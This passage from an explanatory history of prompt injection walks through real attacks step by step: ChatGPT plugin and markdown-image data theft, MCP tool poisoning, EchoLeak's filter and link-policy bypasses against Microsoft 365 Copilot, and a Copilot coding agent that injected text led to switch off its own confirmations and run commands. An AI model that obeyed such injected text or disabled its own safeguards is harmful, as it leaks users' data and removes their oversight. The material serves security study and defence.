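Nicholls considers it "vanishingly unlikely" that the replies came from other people's conversations. The imaginary users wrote in Claude's style, with words Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing". Many of the replies also mentioned Nicholls's work and family, which the application had stored as memories from earlier chats. Asking the model about the source of the text didn't help, because it attributed the text to the user.

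Generating the reply again is a better test. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reports that Richard Weiss got an earlier Claude model to print a 14,000-token document about its character and values. Weiss generated it ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. A model making up a text that long would almost certainly change it between attempts. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had trained the model on a real document, and that most of the extracted versions were fairly accurate. Opus 5, by contrast, returned several times to a story called "The Cartographer's Confession", but the text was different each time.

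However, a text that changes every time can still be a leak. Over 93% of the passages that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT appeared only once in their results. The model had memorised a great many passages, and different attempts produced different ones. Only the match with an outside copy showed that the passages were real.

There is no public copy of another user's private message to compare with a model's output. The next best evidence would be a detail that the model could not guess, such as a working web address containing a long random string. Nasr and colleagues found several such addresses in ChatGPT's output. Accuracy alone does not prove a leak. One of the first strange replies Nicholls received was an accurate biography of Nicholls's late father, a well-known science fiction editor, but the model could have learned most of it from Wikipedia.

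None of the people who published replies from Opus 5 traced any of them to another user's conversation. Anthropic could search its own records for matching messages, but an outsider can only check whether the details in a reply are real.

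## ChatGPT plugins and the first attacks through connected tools

The strange replies from Opus 5 appeared only to the people who had prompted them. Prompt injection also began with people typing tricks into a text box. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), published on 12 September, gave the technique its name. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text into French, could instead follow an instruction contained in the text. It printed a taunt instead of a translation, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

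Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with a separate input for untrusted text. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

Three days after the post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and to announce that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". This embarrassed the startup, but the bot could only post replies.

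### Instructions that wait in a web page

Goodside and the people who teased the bot sent their instructions directly to an application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead put instructions in a web page or email that the model would read. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing such text to running untrusted code.

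To test the idea, the researchers built a chat program on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up addresses and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. In one test, an email got the model to look through the user's address book and forward the attacker's instructions to the contacts, whose own assistants could then be taken over. In another, the model saved part of the instructions in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again.

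The researchers also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in the page's code, in comments that browsers don't display. One of them played a journalist asking about the weather. Bing Chat asked about the journalist's work and name, and later offered a link with a "code" made from the name. The hidden text had only set the goal of persuading the user without raising suspicion, and the model generated the tactics. But the journalist still had to reveal the name and click the link, so this was closer to an automated scam than to a break-in.

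Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak but let the same text through when it came from a web page. Another attack exploited the end-of-document token that had derailed Carlini's conversation with GPT-4. Bing Chat could not finish a sentence containing this token, so the researchers hid an instruction to start every sentence with it. As a result, the chatbot often returned only links.

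Greshake and colleagues give no success rates, although they write that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. They ran the email attacks only in their own program. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft but said it was a "grey area" whether it counted as a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI launched the month after the paper first appeared.

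### From a web page to the user's mail

A plugin let ChatGPT use another company's service. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's launch announcement of 23 March 2023, lists the first plugins, including those from the travel site Expedia, the messaging service Slack, and Zapier, which connects many other applications. Each plugin had one description for people and another for the model. ChatGPT put the documentation for the user's chosen plugins into the conversation, along with the user's messages and the text of any web page it read.

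OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. The company therefore limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, so the plugin could not submit forms. But even a GET request sends the page's address to the server, and that address can contain other people's data. OpenAI acknowledged that the limit reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

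The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, first noticed the problem when he used ChatGPT to open a web page and text on the page triggered a flight search through the Expedia plugin. The search wasted only some time and a few tokens, so he looked for a plugin with access to something more valuable.

On 19 May 2023, Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, described the result as the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that Willison had seen. The user had turned on WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages, and had allowed Zapier to read their Gmail account. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* gives the sequence:

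| What happened | Did the component do its job? |
|---|---|
| The user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page | Yes, this was an ordinary request |
| WebPilot returned the page's text, including the attacker's instruction | Yes, WebPilot fetches text and doesn't judge it |
| The model asked Zapier for the latest email | No, because the user had not asked for this |
| Zapier supplied the email | Yes, the user had given ChatGPT access |
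| The model summarised the email in 20 words and added the summary to a web address | It did the tasks correctly, but for the attacker |
| WebPilot requested that address, and the attacker's server received the summary | Yes, WebPilot opens the addresses it receives |

The main failure was that the model acted on the page's text as if the user had written it. OpenAI had intended the model to call plugins only to do what the user wanted. Zapier received a valid request from an account with the right permission and could not determine whether the user or a web page was behind it. This made ChatGPT a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

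Rehberger demonstrated the attack with a screenshot, which is enough to show that the chain of plugins worked. He gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would have lost an email. The attacker did not have to own the page, because they could put the instruction in a comment on someone else's.

Zapier promptly began asking users to confirm such actions while logged in. A plain confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open it.

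### Other plugins, other permissions

OpenAI required plugins in its store to ask for confirmation before taking an action, but Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that the company did not seem to enforce this rule. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act on their account at another. Rehberger tried a few of these and found several more that a web page could misuse. One, Chat with Code, let a page make all of a user's private code repositories public.

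This plugin drew wider attention when a ChatGPT user reported on Reddit that the chatbot had posted an entry to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub without being asked, apparently with no attacker involved. OpenAI withdrew the plugin a few hours after the story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, but other plugins remained vulnerable.

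Web developers already knew a similar attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attacker usually can't read that site's response. A plugin's response, however, goes back to the model, which can forward it to the attacker, so even a plugin that only reads data puts that data at risk.

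Plugins also had ordinary software flaws. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT plugin vulnerabilities exposed data accounts* describes one in ChatGPT's own login process, which let attackers install a malicious plugin on someone's account without confirmation. The security company Salt Security reported it along with flaws in individual plugins, and the developers released patches without having to change how a model reads text.

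### A picture that carries the data out

WebPilot sent the stolen summary to the attacker's server, but the user's own browser could also send it. ChatGPT displayed replies written in Markdown, which can include images. A Markdown image is a line of text containing the address where the browser should fetch the image. That address can end in extra text, as in `logo.png?q=dentist+on+friday`, and the server usually records the whole address, including this text.

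An attacker who controls the model through a web page can have it write an image link that points to the attacker's server and ends in a summary of the conversation. When ChatGPT's application displays the image, the user's browser requests it from that server, and the request includes the summary. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image can be a single pixel.

Roman Samoilenko discovered this channel at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) explains that his version worked without plugins. A website secretly added instructions to any text that visitors copied, so that they would paste the instructions into ChatGPT themselves. Rehberger found the channel independently a few days later and saw that plugins would make copying and pasting unnecessary.

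Apart from the model, every component again worked as intended: the application displayed formatted text, the browser loaded an image, and the server recorded a request. The combination was unsafe because a model that read text from strangers could control which servers the user's browser contacted. An application developer can remove that ability without retraining the model.

### What the vendors changed

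Rehberger reported the picture problem to four companies. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, *Hacking Google Bard* and *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describe the first fixes:

| Chatbot | Reported | Fixed or first limited | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Pictures load only from a few Bing domains |
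| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | December 2023 | The web version checks an address before loading a picture |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | Pictures load only after the user clicks |
| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Probably a filter against data in picture addresses |

Microsoft used a Content Security Policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load a page's content. Google already had such a list when Rehberger attacked Bard, but it allowed every address under google.com. Anyone can run a small program there with Google's Apps Script service, so Rehberger wrote one that saved the incoming text to a document.

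More than two years later, the email assistant Superhuman had almost the same vulnerability. Its list of allowed image sources included Google's document site, where a Google Form would store any data placed in the image's address. Willison reports that an attacker could use one malicious email to obtain the contents of dozens of others, and that Superhuman fixed this as a high priority. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that received a CVE entry, extended the same technique.

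OpenAI took the longest. It first told Rehberger that displaying pictures was a feature and that it planned no changes, according to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*. The check it added in December did not cover the iPhone app and still let some data through. Rehberger made 36 picture addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT accepted nine of them, enough to spell "hi" with two pictures.

OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained it in *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address that ends in someone's private data will almost certainly be new, so ChatGPT will warn the user or try another site. This is stricter than a list of trusted sites, since a trusted site may redirect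 the browser to an attacker's site.

The attacker can still spell out a message using pages the crawler already knows. If each of $N$ known pages stands for a different symbol, one request carries $\log_2 N$ bits. With 36 pages, each request carries about 5 bits, and a six-digit login code takes six requests. With 4,096 pages, each request carries 12 bits and could stand for a whole word. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests stopping the model from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would stop the attacker from sending the second "l" in "hello". He still considers the new check a significant improvement.

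### One tool's description, another tool's messages

OpenAI later moved from plugins to custom versions of ChatGPT. The wider industry adopted a common standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026) reports that a foundation backed by Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies now runs MCP.

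According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), MCP lets any model connect to any data source without a custom adapter. Connecting ten applications to 50 services might otherwise take 500 adapters, but with MCP it takes only 60 connections to the standard, one for each application and service. But MCP also makes it easy for a user to connect one assistant to both a trusted service and a stranger's program.

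A program called an MCP server offers tools to the model, each with a description of what it does. The application passes these descriptions to the model, much as ChatGPT did with plugin documentation. The security company Invariant Labs warned in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) that an attacker can put instructions in a description, an attack it called tool poisoning. Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers but has a third input for a "sidenote". The tool's description includes instructions for the model to read a private file and put the contents in that third input.

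Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a malicious tool can steal data without the model ever using it. The user's assistant had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and to the attacker's server, which offered a fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker's server supplied a harmless description, and the user approved the tool.
2. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions about WhatsApp. The application did not alert the user to the change.
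3. The user asked the assistant to send a WhatsApp message. The model followed the new description, replacing the recipient's number with the attacker's and adding the user's recent chats to the message.
4. The application asked the user to confirm. The message appeared to be just "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the rest out of view.
5. The user confirmed, and the WhatsApp server sent the message.

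The WhatsApp server worked correctly, sending the message to the number it received. Encryption did not help because the attacker was now the recipient. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, since the server only had to supply a description. But the application had two faults that its developers could fix. It accepted a changed description without new approval, and its confirmation window hid most of the message, so even a careful user might have approved it.

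Invariant then dropped the malicious server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The assistant read the message when it listed the user's chats, and later leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder. The original wording failed, so the researchers made the start of their message look like the end of a record in the chat list. The fake ending resembles the quotation mark in the SQL attack, although no fixed grammar forces the model to treat what follows as a command. The researchers suggest that models may also give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, as OpenAI's ranking of roles would require.

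Invariant sells protection for AI agents and reports no success rate, but it published the instructions it used so that others could check them. Two weeks later, *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, described a related attack. A tool's description contained an instruction to forward the entire conversation once the user typed a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only with valuable data, such as an access key.

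### Someone else's permissions

The picture link works mechanically, so vendors could restrict it by checking it against a list or requiring the user to click. Even with these restrictions, the model can still obey the next malicious page because of how models process text. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

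In 2023, Willison wrote that tools turn prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* reports. Rehberger's attack supports this. A chatbot without plugins could not have followed an instruction to find the latest email and send a summary to a web address, because it had no access to a mailbox. If the mailbox's owner had typed that instruction into ChatGPT with Zapier connected, it would have been a legitimate request. But with the plugins turned on, a stranger could put the same instruction on a web page and have ChatGPT carry it out using the owner's access to the mailbox.

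## EchoLeak and the Copilot coding agent

In Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT plugins, the user had to ask the chatbot to open the attacker's web page. By 2025, an attacker could steal an office worker's data by sending an email and waiting. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025) describes this attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the attack, and Microsoft listed the flaw publicly as CVE-2025-32711.

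Two months later, Microsoft catalogued CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which is a separate product that helps programmers write code. Text in a project could get Copilot's agent to change its own settings and then run commands on the programmer's computer. In both attacks, a model followed a stranger's instructions, and weaknesses in the surrounding software let those instructions harm the user.

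### An email that waits for a question

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before the model runs, a program searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the message arrives in the same mailbox as the company's own messages.

The attacker's email has no effect until the search program picks it out from everything else. Programs of this kind usually compute an embedding for each whole passage and choose the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Ravia assumed that Copilot did something similar. If $q$ is the embedding of the question and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are those of the passages in the attacker's email, the email reaches the model when

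$$\max_i \frac{q \cdot c_i}{\|q\|\,\|c_i\|} > s$$

where $s$ is the lowest similarity that still earns a place in the prompt. Suppose that $s$ is 0.8 and an employee asks about parental leave. An email about training new staff might score 0.5, so Copilot would never read it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that the program would cut into many passages. Each began as a guide to a different office topic, such as new staff or leave, and repeated the attacker's instructions. A passage about leave might score 0.85, and one such passage is enough.

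The researchers also considered changing a few characters in each copy of the text. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they relied on the headings instead.

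Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still have to ask Copilot about one of the topics. The email came up for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate.

### Past the filter and out through Teams

Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, to stop such instructions from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the email's recipient and never mentioning AI. Office emails often contain instructions to their recipients, so a classifier has difficulty distinguishing the attack from ordinary email.

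The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. The researchers got this address to the attacker's server through the image-link channel that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found in ChatGPT. Microsoft's two defences against this channel both had gaps.

Copilot's software removed links to outside websites from the model's answers, but it missed reference-style Markdown links. These put the address on a separate line, with a label that the link's text refers to, instead of next to the text. The software also missed reference-style images, which a browser loads without a click.

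The other defence was a Content Security Policy, as in Bing Chat, but with a longer list of allowed servers, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers searched the list for a server that would contact an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but using it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams had no such requirement. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server.

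| Step | Why it worked | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Anyone can email an employee | None, since email is meant to do this |
| Retrieval | One email covered many topics, and the search mixed outside mail with internal documents | Application design |
| Filter | The instructions looked like normal office mail | Language |
| Choosing the data | The model followed the email's instructions | Language |
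| Link removal | The software missed one notation | Ordinary web security fault |
| Image loading | A permitted Teams service contacted outside addresses | Ordinary web security fault |
| Concealment | The model followed an instruction not to mention the email | Language |

The attacker could reword the language steps freely. The web steps worked only with a particular notation and a particular Teams address.

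Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it, which makes it another confused deputy. Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data, and hopes that a narrower name than prompt injection will lead to narrower defences. Engineers developed a specific protection for stack overflows, one type of memory error, but they could define that error exactly, whereas it's harder to define when an email has influenced an answer too much.

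### Severity and evidence of use

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database, lists both ratings. In both, the attack is easy, needs no account and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage extended beyond the faulty component, which seems the better reading because a fault in the assistant exposed mail and files stored by other services.

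Both scores are based on the attack needing no action from the user, which is debatable because someone has to ask Copilot a question. Neither score supports Ravia's claim that the attack completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data. The attack let an outsider read the data, but the researchers did not show that it could alter any.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record describes the flaw in one sentence and does not identify which step Microsoft fixed.

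There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, and CISA recorded no exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its claim. Nobody could have copied the attack from the published report, because Microsoft fixed the vulnerability before the report came out.

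Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack that criminals could use against a language-model application. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the image link, but the way the malicious text reached the model was new. In the earlier plugin attack, the victim had to bring the text to the model, whereas in EchoLeak Copilot's own search program did so. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, treat the case as a chain in which each defence failed separately.

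### A settings file within the agent's reach

GitHub Copilot's agent works inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that when a user asks about a bug report, the model requests a tool that fetches it, and VS Code adds the text to the conversation. The model can request more tools before it answers, and any of the results may contain text written by a stranger.

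VS Code's main protection was to ask the user before running a dangerous tool, such as one that executes a command. It did not ask before the agent edited a file in the project, because programmers expect an agent to make many small edits and can review them afterwards. But VS Code saved each edit to disk before the review, so clicking "keep" had no effect.

Some of VS Code's own settings were in a file in the same project folder. Rehberger noticed that one of them turned off all confirmations. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it. Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the resulting attack:

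1. The attacker puts instructions in a file, web page or bug report, and a programmer asks the agent about it.
2. The model follows the instructions and asks VS Code to change the setting.
3. VS Code saves the change without asking the programmer.
4. The new setting takes effect immediately, so VS Code no longer asks before running commands.
5. The model requests the attacker's command, and VS Code runs it.

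In Rehberger's demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could run any program. Rehberger also got the agent to download malware and connect the computer to a server that could control it remotely.

VS Code used this file to decide what the agent was allowed to do, so changing a line of text in it could change the agent's permissions. An agent that can write to such a file effectively has every permission the file can grant. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, but it could only destroy bills, while the agent could give itself control of the computer.

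Forbidding changes to that one setting would have left other ways to attack. VS Code can start MCP servers by running commands listed in a configuration file, and it reloads the file after each change. In late May 2025, a GitHub researcher showed that text in a bug report could make the agent replace one of those commands. The new command opened the calculator before the researcher had a chance to review the edit. Other settings contain the location of a program that the editor runs, and The Hacker News (2025) describes how an attacker could point them to a malicious file.

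### How reliable the attack was

Researchers at Persistent Security found the flaw independently. They hid instructions in a project's README, the file that introduces the project, and the attack began when a programmer asked the agent to review the code. Persistent Security's *Part III* reports that the attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini, and still worked after the researchers translated the instructions into other languages. Whatever the wording, the attack depended on the agent making a change that VS Code recognised.

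The researchers call the attack "wormable", meaning it could spread from one computer to another. The hidden text could instruct the agent to copy it into other files, which the programmer might then publish. They demonstrated the text spreading to a main project from a submodule, which is a project stored inside another one. Their comparison with worms that spread by themselves goes too far, because each new victim would have to open an infected project and ask an agent to work on it, and the model would have to follow the hidden instructions again.

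Neither group gives a success rate. Rehberger also tried instructions in invisible characters. These worked several times but were much less reliable, and models often refused to follow them. In GitHub's tests, models often ignored malicious instructions at first, so the researcher had to use techniques similar to those in jailbreaks, such as adding a condition that was always true.

Once an attack worked, however, it was likely to work again, because VS Code set the model to pick the most probable token every time. This setting was meant to make the model's programming answers more consistent.

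### What the patch changed

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and published a CVE entry and a fix on 12 August. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) classifies the flaw as command injection and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. The score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because the attack runs on the victim's computer and requires some action by the victim.

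The entry covers versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, where Rehberger and Persistent Security had demonstrated the attack. Rehberger considered it fixed with the August updates, but VS Code gained broader protection in version 1.104, which GitHub announced on 12 September. According to VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing certain files, such as configuration files, and users could add others to the list. VS Code also stopped the agent from editing files outside the project.

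GitHub's review had found two more ways to steal a programmer's access token. One tool could open web pages on a list of trusted sites without the programmer's approval, but it only checked whether a trusted name appeared somewhere in the address. An attacker could pass the check by putting that name after the address of their own server. Another tool, meant for testing websites on the programmer's own computer, opened outside pages without approval. Both tools now require approval before opening a new address.

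These repairs are ordinary software changes, and none required a new model. A hidden instruction can still make the model request an edit to the settings, but the programmer is now asked to confirm the edit before it happens.

CISA recorded no exploitation of the settings flaw, but it made this assessment only a day after publication, so the record is little evidence of what happened later. Users had to install the update themselves, unlike those affected by EchoLeak, so anyone who delayed remained exposed to an attack whose details were public.

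### Ways around the new protection

The new check on sensitive files also had flaws. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449* describes a path traversal flaw that let an attacker bypass the check. In a path traversal attack, the file path includes steps up or down through folders, so it leads to a location that a simple check misses. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes an attacker who puts a malicious file in a project and waits for the user to ask Copilot to review it.

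On 20 November 2025, Microsoft published another entry, CVE-2025-64660, which affects VS Code versions before 1.106.2. GCVE lists its cause as improper access control. According to The Hacker News, the attack used prompt injection to change workspace configuration files, so the agent was again able to change settings for the program it runs in.

Other companies had made similar design choices. The Hacker News lists separate CVE entries for the programming tools Cursor, Roo Code and Zed, while Anthropic addressed the problem in Claude Code with a security warning. The same article describes a less noticeable way to steal data, in which an injected instruction gets the agent to write a file that links to a description of its format on the attacker's server. The editor automatically fetches this description from an address that contains the stolen data. This works like the image link in a chatbot,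 except that the programming tool makes the request.

GitHub responded differently when a similar problem appeared in Copilot CLI, the command-line version. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* shows that injected text could make the tool download and run malware without the user's approval. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue that did not "present a significant security risk". That is hard to reconcile with the August entry, since in both cases a programmer asks an ordinary question and an attacker's program runs.

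### How much of this was persuasion

One could argue that both attacks were only prompt manipulation, because they would have failed if the model had ignored the attacker's text. Copilot would have summarised an odd email, and the programming agent would have reviewed the README without changing the settings. The settings file was harmless as long as only the programmer controlled its contents.

The attacker needed software faults as well as persuasion to get the data out or run the command. If Microsoft 365 Copilot had been unable to contact an outside server, it could have shown the secret only to an employee who already had access to it. The programming agent could only have made a suspicious request if changes to the settings had required confirmation. Developers could repair these faults without predicting every wording an attacker might use.

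The models could still be tricked after the repairs. GitHub found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be led away from the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but "even it can be reliably tricked". Developers have since replaced these models with ones that may be harder to trick, but Microsoft still does not rely on this. Its current guide, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, tells users that instructions to a model "aren't an enforcement boundary".

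The guide also describes the limits of the protections added in 2025. The agent may ask before it edits a sensitive file with one tool, yet change the same file by running a command. In some modes it doesn't ask at all, and VS Code may still save edits before the user reviews them. Microsoft recommends running commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can reach. By default, programs in Copilot's sandbox can still contact the internet, so a user who wants to prevent data theft has to restrict that access too.

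Microsoft 365 Copilot has needed further repairs since EchoLeak. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command injection flaw that let an attacker obtain information over a network, in almost the same words as the EchoLeak entry. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another leak. Neither repair required customers to do anything. The entries show that fixing EchoLeak did not end data leaks from the product, though they do not establish that either of the later flaws involved an email, as EchoLeak did.

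### Browser agents in 2026

By the summer of 2026, researchers were paying more attention to agents that operate a web browser. These agents are attractive targets because they read pages written by strangers and can use the accounts the user is logged in to. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX got several of these agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test of seven AI browsers, four of which were vulnerable to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data. The difference in results suggests that a browser's design matters, even if all seven rely on models that can misread a page.

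In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July, and argues that the attacks share one flaw. The most clearly described attack, which Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, had little to do with how a model reads text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. It has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks.

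Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person had clicked. Another extension could imitate the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker didn't have to write a persuasive prompt, because Anthropic had provided the task. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

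This is an ordinary confused deputy problem, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would still have been vulnerable. The fix belongs in the extension, which can check whether a click came from the user or from another program. The attacker must first get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is much harder than sending an email.

The BragJack attack, published in September, starts from the same position. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a malicious extension could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The severity depends on what the extension could already do, because one that can read every page gains less from controlling an agent than one with few permissions.

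Agents that remember earlier tasks can also carry an attack from one task to another. In August, the security company Forcepoint published a threat model (an analysis of possible attacks) for what it calls persistent memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that an agent can store hidden text from a web page as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Greshake and colleagues had shown an early form of this in 2023, when their test model saved an attacker's instructions in its notes. A false fact may be harder to catch than a stored instruction because it doesn't have to tell the model to do anything.

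### Coding agents and criminal tools

The weakness that GitHub studied in bug reports also affects other services for programmers. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 22 July that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make coding agents access sensitive data with the programmer's permissions. This report establishes what an attacker could do, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen data this way.

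Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported on 13 August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents with indirect prompt injection. If so, they presumably expect to make money from it, and ready-made tools would let less skilled people attempt such attacks. But the development of such tools is not evidence that anyone has lost data or money.

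The known cases show that these attacks are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Researchers stole data from a real Microsoft product and ran commands through a real programming agent. CISA's early assessments recorded no criminal use of either flaw, but the victim of a successful theft might notice little. In EchoLeak, the employee would have received an answer that did not mention the attacker's email, while the browser loaded an image from a Microsoft address.

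## Why models obey injected text, and a design that limits the damage

The attacks on ChatGPT's plugins, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's coding agent all required a model to treat a stranger's text as a request from its user. Role labels are supposed to prevent this by marking web pages and emails as tool output, which has the lowest authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internals of several models and concluded that the labels have so little effect because models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds.

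If they are right, a role label can't serve as a security boundary, so developers have to put the boundary somewhere else. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, puts it in ordinary code that runs outside the model and controls which actions are allowed.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact, in this case a token's role, from the list of numbers the model computes for that token.

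Real conversations would make poor training material for this probe. Messages with the user label also tend to sound like users, with questions and requests, so the probe might learn to recognise questions instead of labels.

Ye and colleagues therefore used ordinary web text. They wrapped each passage in five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the label that some models use for their private reasoning before an answer. Suppose the passage is a paragraph about ferry timetables. The model reads the same paragraph five times, and only the label changes, so any consistent difference in its internal numbers must come from the label. For a token with the internal list $h_t$, a probe of this kind gives each role $r$ the probability

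$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are numbers that the probe learns for that role, and the sum runs over all five roles. The training set for each model had 1,250 passages.

The researchers first tried the probe on gpt-oss-20b with a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the average probability of being reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. A probe that detected only labels should have had nothing to detect once the researchers removed them all, but the figure for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, it was 85%, and the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of being the user's.

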